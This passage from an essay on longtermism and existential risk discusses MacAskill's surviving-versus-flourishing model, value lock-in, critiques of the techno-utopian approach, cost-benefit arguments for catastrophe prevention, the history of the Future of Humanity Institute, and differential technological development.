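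Dichotomy is therefore very doubtful as a claim about every future. A weaker version is more believable, namely that most permanent changes for the worse would be bad enough to count as existential catastrophes. If so, the world government would be an exception, but maxipok would still be a good guide in most cases.

### Surviving and flourishing

*Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), the first essay in a series from the research organisation Forethought, compares the two aims. MacAskill defines "surviving" as the probability of avoiding a future of roughly zero value this century, whether the cause would be extinction or a permanent loss of human control. "Flourishing" is how good the future is if we avoid that, as a percentage of the best we could feasibly achieve. Multiplying the two gives the expected value of the future. His illustrative figures, which he says are close to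 his own views, are 80% for surviving and 10% for flourishing.

| Situation | Surviving | Flourishing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| At present | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| No risk to survival | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| A slightly better future | 80% | 12.5% | 10% |
| The best feasible future | 80% | 100% | 80% |

If the chance of survival is 80% and flourishing is at 10%, raising flourishing to 12.5% is worth as much as removing all risk to survival. Raising flourishing to 100% would add 72 percentage points to the future's expected value, 36 times the 2 points gained by guaranteeing survival. If the chance of survival were 99% and flourishing were at 1%, the ratio would be almost 10,000.

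Nobody can solve either problem completely, so these ratios show the room for improvement, not what the next dollar would achieve. Raising survival from 80% to 80.8% does as much good as raising flourishing from 10% to 10.1%, because each is a proportional increase of 1%. The model doesn't show which would cost less.

MacAskill adds that a world that needs rescuing from extinction is probably worse governed than average. If such worlds would be only half as good, rescuing them is worth half as much as the model suggests. He also thinks that fewer people work on flourishing than on survival, since nearly everyone has selfish reasons to avoid dying in a catastrophe. But he concedes that progress on flourishing is probably harder, so he claims only that the two aims are of roughly similar priority.

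Part of the disagreement with maxipok is about what counts as an existential catastrophe. In Ord's chapter, a future can count as one only if it is worth at most about a tenth of what it could have been. If something locked humanity into MacAskill's 10% future, preventing that would reduce existential risk, so maxipok would already recommend it. But if humanity was always likely to end up there, that outcome might not count as a catastrophe under an expected-value definition, and maxipok would then not take the loss into account.

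### Is a great future a narrow target?

The case for working on flourishing depends on the 10% being realistic. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, argue that a future can look wonderful and still fall far short. They call a future "mostly great" if it achieves at least half the value of the best feasible one, and give several examples of single mistakes that might prevent this:

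- People treat conscious digital minds as property, although those minds could have had much better lives.
- They give digital minds full voting rights, and the fast-growing digital population ends up controlling a society that no longer has the human values that matter.
- They fill the future with blissful minds that have no friendships or knowledge, and those turn out to be essential to a good life.
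- They let whoever arrives first claim other star systems, so a handful of people control nearly everything.

The first two examples pull in opposite directions, which is part of the point. Often no choice is safe on every reasonable moral view.

Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate how such mistakes compound by treating the value of a future as the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Their figures fit a model with five factors. A future that scores 0.5 on each has a value of 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. One that scores 1 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth has a value of 0.1. Only one future in a thousand has a value above about 0.48, and only about 1.5% reach half of that.

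Most of this result comes from multiplying the five scores. If we average them instead, the best one in a thousand futures is worth about 0.87, and about 69% of futures reach half of that. Multiplication makes sense for some pairs of factors, since a vast population is worth little if nobody in it is happy. It is less convincing for others, because a happy and free society with too little diversity seems flawed but far from worthless.

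They also look at whole theories of value and find that most are "fussy", meaning that few likely futures would be mostly great by their standards. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use, a perfect civilisation that fills the Milky Way but leaves the rest of the reachable universe empty achieves one part in 20 billion of the possible value. If the value of good things and the badness of bad things each have their own ceiling, one star system's worth of suffering might spoil an otherwise perfect universe. Adding good and bad together before applying a ceiling makes a great future easier to reach, but a tiny change in the balance between them can then turn a future as bad as extinction into a near-best one.

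A fussy view is hard to accept because, as Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge, it can imply that a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction is better than a guaranteed future that seems truly wonderful. To show how much depends on the theory, they compare a safe plan with an ambitious one. The safe plan has a 5% chance of a near-best future, a 90% chance of Common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious plan has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The following results use their sample values, with a near-best future counted as 1 and the dystopia as the worst feasible future.

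| Theory | Safe plan | Ambitious plan |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on good or bad | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| A ceiling and a floor | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| A ceiling but no floor | 0.77 | About −1,000 |

The ambitious plan is far better under the first theory and disastrous under the last. Someone unsure which theory is right should hesitate to gamble on a near-best future, even if she agrees that an ordinary utopia might miss most of the possible value.

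The argument for a narrow target is also in tension with the argument against Dichotomy. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that the best uses of resources are probably far better than most others, which would support Dichotomy if one civilisation controlled everything. The two arguments are compatible only if different groups share the resources, or if value varies for other reasons. MacAskill and Assadi's point about shared resources is therefore more important to the case against maxipok than it first appears.

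### Lock-in

These improvements matter little to the far future unless they last. MacAskill and Assadi call the view that only extinction has lasting effects "persistence skepticism". They point out that this view would not support maxipok even if it were true. If AI systems killed everyone and built their own civilisation, a civilisation that began with humans would still exist. Someone who cared only about keeping such a civilisation going would have no reason to prevent the takeover, although Ord considers it the greatest existential risk.

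They also think the view is wrong, because this century may bring lock-in, where civilisation enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. They describe two main ways this could happen.

**Permanent institutions.** Someone might use artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match humans at most tasks, to enforce a constitution. Like the superintelligence in Greaves and MacAskill's example, it would not age and could copy itself. It could also check its current goals against its original ones. A dictator who held power for only ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and develop AGI before those ran out.

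The distances between stars are so great that defenders may be able to hold a star system against a much stronger attacker. They could surround it with protective dust or threaten to destroy its resources if anyone attacked. The first groups to settle might then keep their territory and their values indefinitely.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* makes the argument at greater length. In Forethought's summary, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill adds a global concentration of power, the first immortal beings, the design of new kinds of beings and people's ability to modify themselves in lasting ways. He says he is not very confident that such events will occur, but he and Assadi think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. This claim is modest if the risk of extinction is near the superforecasters' 1%, but becomes bold as the risk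 approaches Ord's 1 in 6, a figure that covers all existential catastrophes.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that any lock-in would last forever. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he argues that even a power that dominated the Earth for a very long time would face competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. That is one ten-thousandth of the ten trillion years in Newberry's scenario for the Milky Way, but 200,000 times as long as civilisation has existed. Hanson's objection therefore lowers the stakes but leaves them large.

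Fixed goals might also be less stable than they sound. A system ordered to protect "persons" would have to decide whether digital minds or radically altered humans were persons, and new evidence could change its answer. The goal would then mean something different, so copying its wording exactly does not guarantee the same effects in a million years.

If lock-in is a real danger, we could try to delay it or to improve what becomes permanent. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that important treaties should expire unless governments renew them, and they propose a temporary ban on claiming resources in space. They would also like several countries and companies to share control over AGI, so that none dominates. Hanson reports that MacAskill wants a central power strong enough to halt change for a while and limit competition between values. This is riskier than an expiring treaty, because a power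 strong enough to prevent lock-in might become permanent itself.

### Is maxipok still a good rule?

A rule of thumb can be useful even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer. "Save part of your income" is good advice, even though it is wrong for someone who is starving. MacAskill and Assadi acknowledge that they are making maxipok more precise, but their version is stronger than anything Bostrom claimed in 2013. Refuting it shows that preventing existential catastrophe is not always close to the best choice. To show that people should stop using maxipok as a rule of thumb, they would need to show that another rule leads to better decisions.

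They propose that we "avoid negative lock-in events, and improve any lock-ins that do occur". This goal covers more of what matters but is harder to apply. A donor can often tell whether a project makes a deadly pandemic less likely, but it is much harder for her to tell which of two constitutions for AGI would lead to a better civilisation over a million years, and she has little hope of learning from her mistakes. MacAskill's concession that flourishing is harder to improve is therefore serious. If the proportional improvement from an extra dollar spent on flourishing were a hundredth of that from a dollar spent on survival, it would do a hundredth as much good, however much room for improvement there was.

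Preventing extinction also attracts wider agreement. The governments of the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that could kill everyone, but they are unlikely to agree on which values should last forever. People who try to improve those values may also cancel out each other's work. If one donor spends $1 million to make the future more religious and another spends the same to make it less so, both may achieve nothing, though they could both fund the same vaccine research.

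This objection is much weaker against measures that leave the choice of values open. MacAskill says we have almost no idea what the best feasible future would look like, and that committing to one now would be a great mistake. He would rather aim for what he calls "viatopia", a state in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish and people make major decisions after careful reflection. Bostrom wanted something very similar when he argued for keeping our options open. A religious donor and a secular one could both support a treaty that expires after thirty years, since each might hope to win the argument in the meantime.

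Maxipok therefore remains a reasonable guide for choosing between, for example, a vaccine programme and an asteroid survey, because neither is likely to change how people live a thousand years from now. It is least reliable when a safety measure would itself be hard to reverse. Before supporting a permanent world government, someone who cares about the far future should ask how much worse it would make every later century, and whether a weaker or temporary institution could remove most of the risk.

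## Whether public policy should rest on the far future

A government that tries to help people a million years from now spends the money of citizens who may not share that aim, whereas a private donor spends her own. A government can also tax its citizens, ban some of their activities and spy on them. Longtermism's influence on officials is therefore a separate concern from whether it is true. *What “longtermism” gets wrong about climate change* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) quotes a UN Dispatch article reporting that the United Nations was starting to embrace longtermism.

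### The techno-utopian approach

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that one set of values has dominated the study of existential risk since Bostrom's first papers. They call it the techno-utopian approach, and it combines transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism, the view that we ought to maximise total well-being. They claim that the best-known books share the same vision of the future, but not that every researcher accepts all three views. When they first posted the paper in December 2021, they worked at research centres in Oxford and Cambridge that study existential risk.

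Cremer and Kemp's main complaint is that the field's definitions build in contested values. Under Bostrom's 2013 scheme, a society that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress would count as permanent stagnation. That puts it in the same broad class as a nuclear war that kills everyone next year. They expect many people to find this strange.

Bostrom at least states his values openly. Ord leaves "potential" undefined, and Cremer and Kemp think this hides his values without removing them. For example, Ord counts a permanent return to life without farming as an existential catastrophe, but someone who cares most about virtue or equality may not agree. Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what to do with its future. Cremer and Kemp reply that we can't tell which risks to remove until we know what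 we are protecting.

This reply is only partly right, because nearly everyone can agree to start with asteroids and engineered plagues. Agreement is harder when people dispute which course is the risky one. Ord recommends research on making advanced AI safe. Someone who sees no need for such AI would rather delay or stop it. Cremer and Kemp think the field dismisses that option too quickly, and they cite a 1976 convention that seems to have curtailed research on weather modification as a weapon.

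### Who chooses the risks?

Most researchers in the field work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of their money comes from a few very rich donors. Cremer and Kemp also cite a survey in which under a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes total utilitarianism. They suspect that researchers' tastes affect which dangers get attention. Data limit claims about climate change, but nobody can yet rule out a speculative story in which AI kills everyone. Cremer and Kemp would rather ask how much each process adds to overall risk, given the hazard itself and society's vulnerabilities and exposure.

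Cremer and Kemp also fear the measures that might be taken to prevent human extinction. Governments often use emergencies to take powers that they later keep, and human extinction would be the greatest emergency. American presidents, for instance, gained the authority to launch nuclear weapons alone because of the threat of sudden nuclear war. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom describes "freedom tags", devices with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear. Cremer and Kemp worry that an aspiring autocrat could cite such proposals.

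They recommend four reforms:

1. Study how likely catastrophes are separately from how bad extinction would be and what kind of society is worth having.
2. State the moral and factual assumptions behind each risk estimate.
3. Borrow better methods from climate science and disaster research.
4. Recruit people with more varied values and backgrounds, and put policy proposals to assemblies of ordinary citizens.

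They expect citizens to restrain policies based on the far future, since a diverse group would be unlikely to agree to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny increase in the chance of a high-tech paradise.

One reply is that an unpopular view may still be true, as the early opponents of slavery showed. Cremer and Kemp accept this, but argue that relying on one unusual view is dangerous when we are unsure which view is right. Another reply is that a small group with unusual values may do useful work that everyone else neglects. That is a fair defence of researchers and donors, but a weaker one once they advise governments. A harder problem for Cremer and Kemp is that future people can't attend an assembly, so democracy protects them from the living less well than it protects the living from longtermists.

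The most important reply is that we can worry about extinction without accepting any of the three values. Cremer and Kemp grant this, citing the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent future births. They add that such reasons don't support strong longtermism. Someone could therefore accept most of their criticism and still want governments to do much more to prevent extinction.

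### Could astronomical stakes excuse harm today?

Torres, who wrote the history of the field with Beard, makes a more hostile argument in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021). Torres imagines Greaves and MacAskill facing two buttons. The first saves a million living people. The second cuts the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, which on their restricted estimate is worth 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁴ = 1 million future lives. Torres says they would have to toss a coin. If a tiny change in risk can be worth a million lives, a large enough future might seem to excuse an atrocity, or at least indifference to the poor.

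Strong longtermism, as a claim about value, does not by itself excuse atrocity. That would require the further premise that we may do anything to people if the expected benefit is large enough. Many people instead accept side constraints, which are limits on how we may treat others even for the sake of a better outcome. A government that respects these limits may pay for an asteroid survey but may not massacre a village, however many future lives a minister thinks the massacre would save.

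But Greaves and MacAskill can't give this answer as their argument stands, because it moves from value to duty by relying on the Stakes Principle, under which ordinary prohibitions no longer hold when enough is at stake. To give it, they would have to restrict the principle to what we may keep for ourselves, such as our income, and exclude what we may do to others. This restriction seems sensible, and longtermists who want to influence governments should make it explicit.

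Moral uncertainty is another reason for restraint. A minister who is 80% confident in the total view should still take seriously the 20% chance that a massacre would be a terrible wrong whatever its benefits. But Cremer and Kemp point out that if we weight each theory's values by its probability and add them up, the total view tends to outweigh the others as soon as we assume a huge future population. Uncertainty restrains the minister only if she uses another method, such as ruling out acts that several plausible theories forbid.

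Bostrom offered maxipok only as a rule of thumb, so it doesn't commit him to every act that would raise the odds of survival. But he has argued that countries might sometimes be right to strike first against a state that insists on developing a technology able to destroy the biosphere. Many people would accept that as self-defence, but it shows that the worry about drastic measures has some basis.

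In *The Hinge of History*, Singer (2021) worries more about misuse of longtermism than about its logic. In the Common Dreams (2021) version, he credits Torres with the objection and compares longtermism with Marx's vision of communism, which Lenin and Stalin used to justify their crimes. He says he isn't suggesting that anyone who holds such views today would condone atrocities. Whatever longtermism implies, the objection assumes only that powerful people may find it convenient. They may find national security and many other causes convenient too, so the objection is a better argument for strong legal limits on governments than for ignoring extinction.

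In *Response to Phil Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, Haydn Belfield concedes that many of the criticisms of Bostrom are right, but argues that newer versions of longtermism, such as Ord's, avoid them. This is true of Ord's main argument, which concerns a 1 in 6 risk rather than a billionth of a percentage point. It is less true of Greaves and MacAskill, because the comparison behind the two buttons comes from their 2021 paper.

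#### Neglect of the poor

Side constraints don't answer the charge of neglect, because a donor who funds AI safety instead of bednets hasn't attacked anyone. Neglect can arise whenever someone with a limited budget ranks projects by expected value. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, published in *Radical Philosophy*, adds that longtermism draws attention away from present misery and leaves harmful economic structures unexamined.

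Torres's most striking evidence is a passage from Beckstead's thesis, which says it now seemed to him substantially more important to save a life in a rich country than in a poor one, other things being equal, because richer countries innovate more and their workers produce more. Other things are rarely equal, since bednets save lives in poor countries so cheaply. But the passage shows how concern for long-run effects can lead someone to value people by their usefulness, and a government that treated its citizens this way would deserve Torres's criticism.

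How much the poor would lose also depends on the amount spent and where the money comes from. In *Will humans survive the next 100 years?* (2024), Singer discusses Ord's suggestion that the world spend 1% of its income on reducing the risk of extinction, a thousand times what Ord thought governments were spending in 2020. Despite his earlier warning, Singer says it would be hard to argue that this is too much. It would leave 99% for everything else, but the charge of neglecting the poor would be fair if the money came out of foreign aid.

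### The case from people alive today

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should do far more to prevent catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all. They use cost-benefit analysis, which US agencies already apply to rules on road safety and pollution. This analysis requires a value of a statistical life. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $700 to cut their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $7 million to save one life on average, so the value of a statistical life is $7 million.

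Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures for the United States:

| Measure | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Pandemic preparedness, as in the Biden administration's 2023 budget | $176.4 billion |
| A network that monitors water and sewage for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Reducing the risk of nuclear war | Up to $10 billion |
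| AI safety and governance | Up to $10 billion |

The total is about $320 billion, which they round up to $400 billion to be cautious. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, and calculate the benefit as follows:

1. They take Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%.
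2. If the risk is the same in every decade, it is about 1.85% in the next one.
3. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of humanity. Each American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying in one this decade, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.
4. They assume that the package would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and so each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. Among 330 million people, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
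5. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
6. They then discount by 7% a year for ten years, the harshest rate that US guidance recommends, which leaves $646 billion.

The package is worth more than it costs. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even on the strictest person-affecting view. If it cuts risk by 0.5 percentage points, a life is valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3%, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

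The weakest step is the assumption that the package would cut the risk by 0.1 points, which is a judgement, not a measurement. Counting only living Americans, the package would break even if it cut the risk by about 0.08 points, or 4% of the decade's risk, which seems a modest requirement. But if the risk were a tenth of what Ord's figures imply and the package removed the same share of it, the benefit would be about $65 billion, or $160 billion on the more generous values, and the package would cost more than it was worth. Ord's figures for AI and pandemics also include catastrophes that might leave most people alive.

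The pandemic measures have firmer support because the case for them doesn't depend on any forecast of an unprecedented disaster. COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, by one estimate. If a pandemic that bad occurs about once a century, cutting the yearly risk from 1% to 0.8% is worth 0.002 × $16 trillion = $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost.

### What only longtermism would pay for

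Cost-benefit analysis also limits how much a government should spend on reducing the risk. On the cautious figures above, removing the entire risk for the decade would be worth about $12 trillion to Americans, so no programme that cost more would pass. A policy that treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss would have no such limit. Shulman and Thornley suggest that a government following such a policy might pay scientists large salaries to abandon research that carries even a very small risk, or build underground colonies whose residents never leave. It might fund this by raising taxes and cutting pensions, medical care, parks and the arts.

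Shulman and Thornley think a democracy should not adopt such a policy. Most citizens care only to a limited extent about whether future generations exist, so a government that imposed these burdens would lose their support. They also see a moral objection to overriding citizens' preferences. They advise longtermists to commit to the cost-benefit standard, even in private, because people who fear that longtermists would go too far may shut them out altogether.

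They add that longtermists would lose little, because the best measures pass the cost-benefit test anyway and later ones reduce risk by less. Suppose an engineered virus has a 10% chance of starting to spread this decade and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1%. If safer laboratories would halve the first chance and sewage monitoring the second, whichever measure is introduced first removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, and the other removes only 0.25.

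The example shows diminishing returns, but it does not show that the remainder is unimportant. On the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, 0.25 percentage points amounts to 250 billion expected lives. A committed longtermist is unlikely to consider that a small loss. Shulman and Thornley's better arguments are therefore that the stronger policy would never last and that citizens are entitled to refuse it.

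The two policies also rank dangers differently. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, but the chance that one causes an existential catastrophe at 0.1%. Preventing nuclear war is therefore an excellent way to protect people now alive, but a longtermist government with the same budget would probably move some of the money to reducing the risks from AI and pandemics.

### The test case of refuges

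A refuge is a well-stocked shelter whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. Suppose, with invented figures, that refuges for 1,000 Americans cost $16.5 billion over a decade. With a 1.85% chance of a global catastrophe, they would save at most 18.5 lives in expectation. Valued at $11.8 million each, those lives are worth about $220 million, so the refuges fail the test because they cost about 75 times as much as their benefit. If they also cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000, they would save a billion future lives in expectation on the restricted estimate, at a cost of $16.50 each.

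Shulman and Thornley's solution is to count what citizens would pay to honour their moral commitments, which they call altruistic willingness to pay. The US Department of Justice did something similar when it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges, enough to cover the ones in this example.

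This is a good compromise for a democracy, but it makes the protection of future people depend on the generosity of the living. We don't usually think a minority's claim to protection depends on how much everyone else would pay for it. Shulman and Thornley answer that longtermists should persuade their fellow citizens to care more, as environmentalists have done over the past six decades.

### What the public supports

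Some survey results are encouraging for them. In a 2022 study by Lucius Caviola and colleagues, which Shulman and Thornley cite, respondents tended to think that creating happy people is good. In Schubert and colleagues' study, many more participants judged extinction uniquely bad because of the reminder of long-term consequences. Cremer and Kemp report strong public support for action on climate change and little for using nuclear weapons. They add that people often become more concerned after discussing a subject in depth, and that citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended sweeping reforms.

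Coleman and colleagues' results are less promising, because the median participant put the risk far below the level at which preventing extinction would become society's highest priority. People could still support a modest programme, since a policy can be worth paying for without being the highest priority. The $5 a year is Shulman and Thornley's illustration, not a survey result, and we can't tell from people's views on whether extinction is bad how much tax they would pay to prevent it. A citizens' assembly could help to find out, because its members would hear the arguments and the price before answering.

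## How the framing has shaped macrostrategy research

The idea of existential risk has changed what some researchers study. It gives virologists and astronomers who track asteroids a common measure for comparing their work, which they normally lack. On Ord's estimates, eliminating the risk from asteroids and comets would cut the chance of an existential catastrophe this century by 0.0001 percentage points. Laboratory rules that removed a thirtieth of the risk from engineered pandemics would cut it by about 0.1 percentage points, roughly a thousand times as much.

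The size of the future also gives researchers a reason to take up neglected and speculative questions, since an unlikely problem may matter more than a familiar one if its effects would be permanent. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, describes a method that follows from this, using rough numbers to settle questions of principle. If one factor is many orders of magnitude larger than another, a researcher can be very unsure about both and still know which matters more. Sandberg's example is Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*. The method fails when the uncertainty is as large as the gap between the factors, and Thorstad thinks this has happened in some of the field's best-known calculations.

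### The Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, with funding for three years. On its first website, FHI said it aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects". By 2016, it took up a question only if it was critically important for humanity's future and unduly neglected, and if the researchers had some idea of how to answer it.

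The European Union funded FHI's first major project, on the ethics of human enhancement. According to Sandberg, academics and the public were still very interested in the subject by about 2010, but it looked minor compared with artificial intelligence and global catastrophes, so most of the institute moved on. If the institute had chosen topics by academic interest, it would have had good reason to continue.

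AI became a main topic partly by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risk, and the chapter on AI grew until it became a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Its members later decided that safe designs would not be enough if companies and governments used them badly, and in 2017 they set up a programme on AI governance. The programme grew into FHI's largest team and left the university in 2021.

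The same reasoning led the Future of Humanity Institute's macrostrategy group to study the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations. If life is common, something may usually destroy civilisations before they spread, which would suggest that ours will probably be destroyed too. Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord argued in 2018 that we know so little about how often life and intelligence arise that an almost empty universe should not surprise us. On their account, the absence of visible aliens is much weaker evidence that we are doomed than it seems.

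The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had about 40 staff at its peak. It received its largest grant, £13.3 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy, in 2018, but much of the money remained unspent because the Faculty of Philosophy limited hiring. The faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising from 2020 and later decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Its closing statement attributed the closure to "administrative headwinds". Sandberg, who worked there and warns that his history is not unbiased, concedes that FHI put too little effort into university politics and misjudged how colleagues would receive its messages.

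### Crucial considerations

In his 2014 talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom defined a crucial consideration as one that "radically changes the expected value of pursuing some high-level subgoal". He imagines a hiker who carefully adjusts her route by compass and then notices that the magnet has come loose. Her earlier adjustments are worthless, because she may have been walking in the wrong direction.

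Sometimes one crucial consideration reverses a conclusion and the next reverses it back. Bostrom calls such a sequence a deliberation ladder. Faster economic growth is an example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that technology will remain safe for another 40 years, and that a dangerous period of 100 years will follow, with a 0.2% chance of extinction each year, until new safeguards end the danger.

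1. Growth pays for medicine, education and comfort, so faster growth seems good.
2. If progress doubles in speed, the dangerous period starts in 20 years instead of 40. The chance of extinction within the next 40 years rises from zero to about 4%, so faster growth now seems bad.
3. Doubling the speed also shortens the dangerous period from 100 years to 50. The total chance of extinction falls from 18% to just under 10%, so faster growth seems good after all.

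The third step is the first of two arguments that Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) make in *Existential Risk and Growth*, an updated version of Aschenbrenner's model of how societies pay for safety. The second is that richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for protection. *Securing posterity*, published in Works in Progress, adds that stopping growth would not help if it left us in the dangerous period. In its example, a civilisation that stayed there for 1,000 years would have an 86% chance of dying out.

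The third step holds only if the danger lasts for a period that growth can shorten. If most of the risk comes from a single event, such as switching on the first superintelligent system, there is no such period, and faster growth leaves people less time to prepare, which would reverse the conclusion again. Bostrom said in 2014 that he found it very difficult to tell whether faster growth was good or bad, and that colleagues who had thought hard about it disagreed.

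Bostrom acknowledged that such doubts can extend even to minor actions. A secretary who sets up a mailing list for Oxford's computer scientists makes their work slightly more efficient. If the main effect is to bring AI sooner, she may have made the world worse in expectation. Few people could live by such reasoning, and Bostrom did not suggest they should. He advised against hasty, irrevocable action, and thought we should change our minds less than a striking new argument seems to warrant, since another may soon follow. He also suggested giving weight to several moral theories, as if each had delegates in a parliament in proportion to its probability.

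### Choosing the order of inventions

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result concerns growth that speeds up every kind of technology equally. Differential technological development, an idea from Bostrom's 2002 paper, is the policy of slowing technologies that raise existential risk and speeding up those that reduce it.

The case for differential technological development starts from the conjecture that people will eventually develop every useful general technology unless civilisation collapses. If so, we can't avoid the dangerous ones, but we may be able to choose which come first. Bostrom gives the example of molecular nanotechnology, which would build things with atomic precision but could also produce terrible weapons. He would prefer superintelligence to come first, because a safe superintelligence could protect us from those weapons, while nanotechnology would not help make superintelligence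 safe.

Suppose nanotechnology and superintelligence each carry a 10% risk of extinction when they arrive, but superintelligence would cut the risk from nanotechnology to 1% if it came first. If nanotechnology comes first, the total risk is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 19%. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 1 − (0.9 × 0.99) = 10.9%. Developing superintelligence first therefore lowers the total risk by more than 40%, even though both technologies still arrive.

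Bostrom applied this thinking to a list of "signposts", broad trends that we can observe and might want more or less of. He stressed that his views were tentative.

| Wanted more or faster | Wanted less or slower | Could not tell |
|---|---|---|
| Methods for controlling AI | Artificial intelligence | Economic growth |
| Biological enhancement of human thinking | Computer hardware | Prevention of small and medium-sized catastrophes |
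| International peace and cooperation | Nanotechnology | |
| The effective altruism movement | Synthetic biology | |

He wanted slower progress in hardware because people with enormous computing power might be able to create AI without understanding it. But he noted that someone who expected nanotechnology to kill us soon might want AI as quickly as possible. The policy works only as well as we can tell which technologies protect us, and many can both protect and harm us. Synthetic biology, for example, could produce vaccines as well as new diseases. Less careful rivals may also overtake a group that slows its own work.

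### Is the present unusually influential?

A donor who wants to improve the far future must also decide when to act. She should spend her money now if our time offers unusually good opportunities, but invest it if later people will have better ones. Bostrom thought we might be fairly close to a "pivot point of history", close enough to see what will shape the future but too far away to see clearly what to do about it.

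MacAskill argued against a strong version of this idea in "Are We Living at the Hinge of History?" (2020). He accepted that our time could be the most influential of all if existential risk is high only now, or if values are about to become permanent, but he gave two reasons to doubt that it is. First, if civilisation lasts for a million centuries, the chance that any particular century is the most influential would seem to be one in a million before we look at the evidence, and he thought the evidence too weak to overcome those odds. Second, people's ability to shape events has grown as they have learned more. Someone in 1600 who wanted to help humanity in the long run would have had little idea how to do it, and we should expect our successors to know more than we do.

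Ord replied that the one-in-a-million starting point is wrong, because early centuries are more likely than late ones to be pivotal. Suppose, for illustration, that each century has a 1% chance of bringing extinction or lock-in if neither has happened yet, and that nobody can change very much afterward. The first century then has a 1% chance of being decisive, which is 10,000 times MacAskill's starting figure. A century far in the future has almost no chance, because the decisive event will probably have happened already. Mogensen also objected to both of MacAskill's arguments and to ambiguities in his definition of influence.

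Ord's point seems right, but a donor can do much good in a decisive century only if she knows what would help. The argument for saving is therefore strongest if the decisive events are distant, and very weak if they may happen within a few decades. Since 2025 MacAskill has mostly written as if they may happen that soon. This is consistent with his earlier paper, because our time could be extremely influential without being the most influential.

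### From extinction to grand challenges

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi describe how researchers have widened their concern in steps. Fear of nuclear winter drew attention to human extinction, and Bostrom extended the concern to every existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi want to extend it again, to events that would permanently make the future somewhat better or worse. Each step adds problems that the previous aim would leave out.

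| Problem | Prevent human extinction | Prevent existential catastrophe | Improve lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A virus that could kill everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI that takes control but keeps some humans alive | No | Yes, if most of the future's value is lost | Yes |
| A permanent dictatorship | Only if it makes extinction more likely | Yes, if it is bad enough | Yes |
| The legal rights of digital minds | No | Only if a mistake could ruin the future | Yes |
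| Rules for dividing up resources in space | No | Only if a mistake could ruin the future | Yes |

MacAskill and Assadi call the problems on their wider agenda "grand challenges", meaning events where people's decisions would change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. For example, if there is a 20% chance that rules adopted soon will permanently govern space, and good rules would make the future 1% better than bad ones, the choice of rules changes expected value by 0.2%, so adopting them counts as a grand challenge.

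The same threshold can exclude an ordinary extinction risk. Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of extinction from a pandemic in the next century at 1 in 22,000. Removing that risk would add about 0.005%, far too little to meet the threshold. On Ord's figure of 1 in 30 for an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic, it would add over 3%. The two figures measure slightly different things, but they differ by a factor of more than 700, so any list of problems based on the threshold will be much less precise than the threshold looks. The threshold also measures only how much is at stake, so a decision can meet it even if nobody knows which choice would be better or how to influence the decision.

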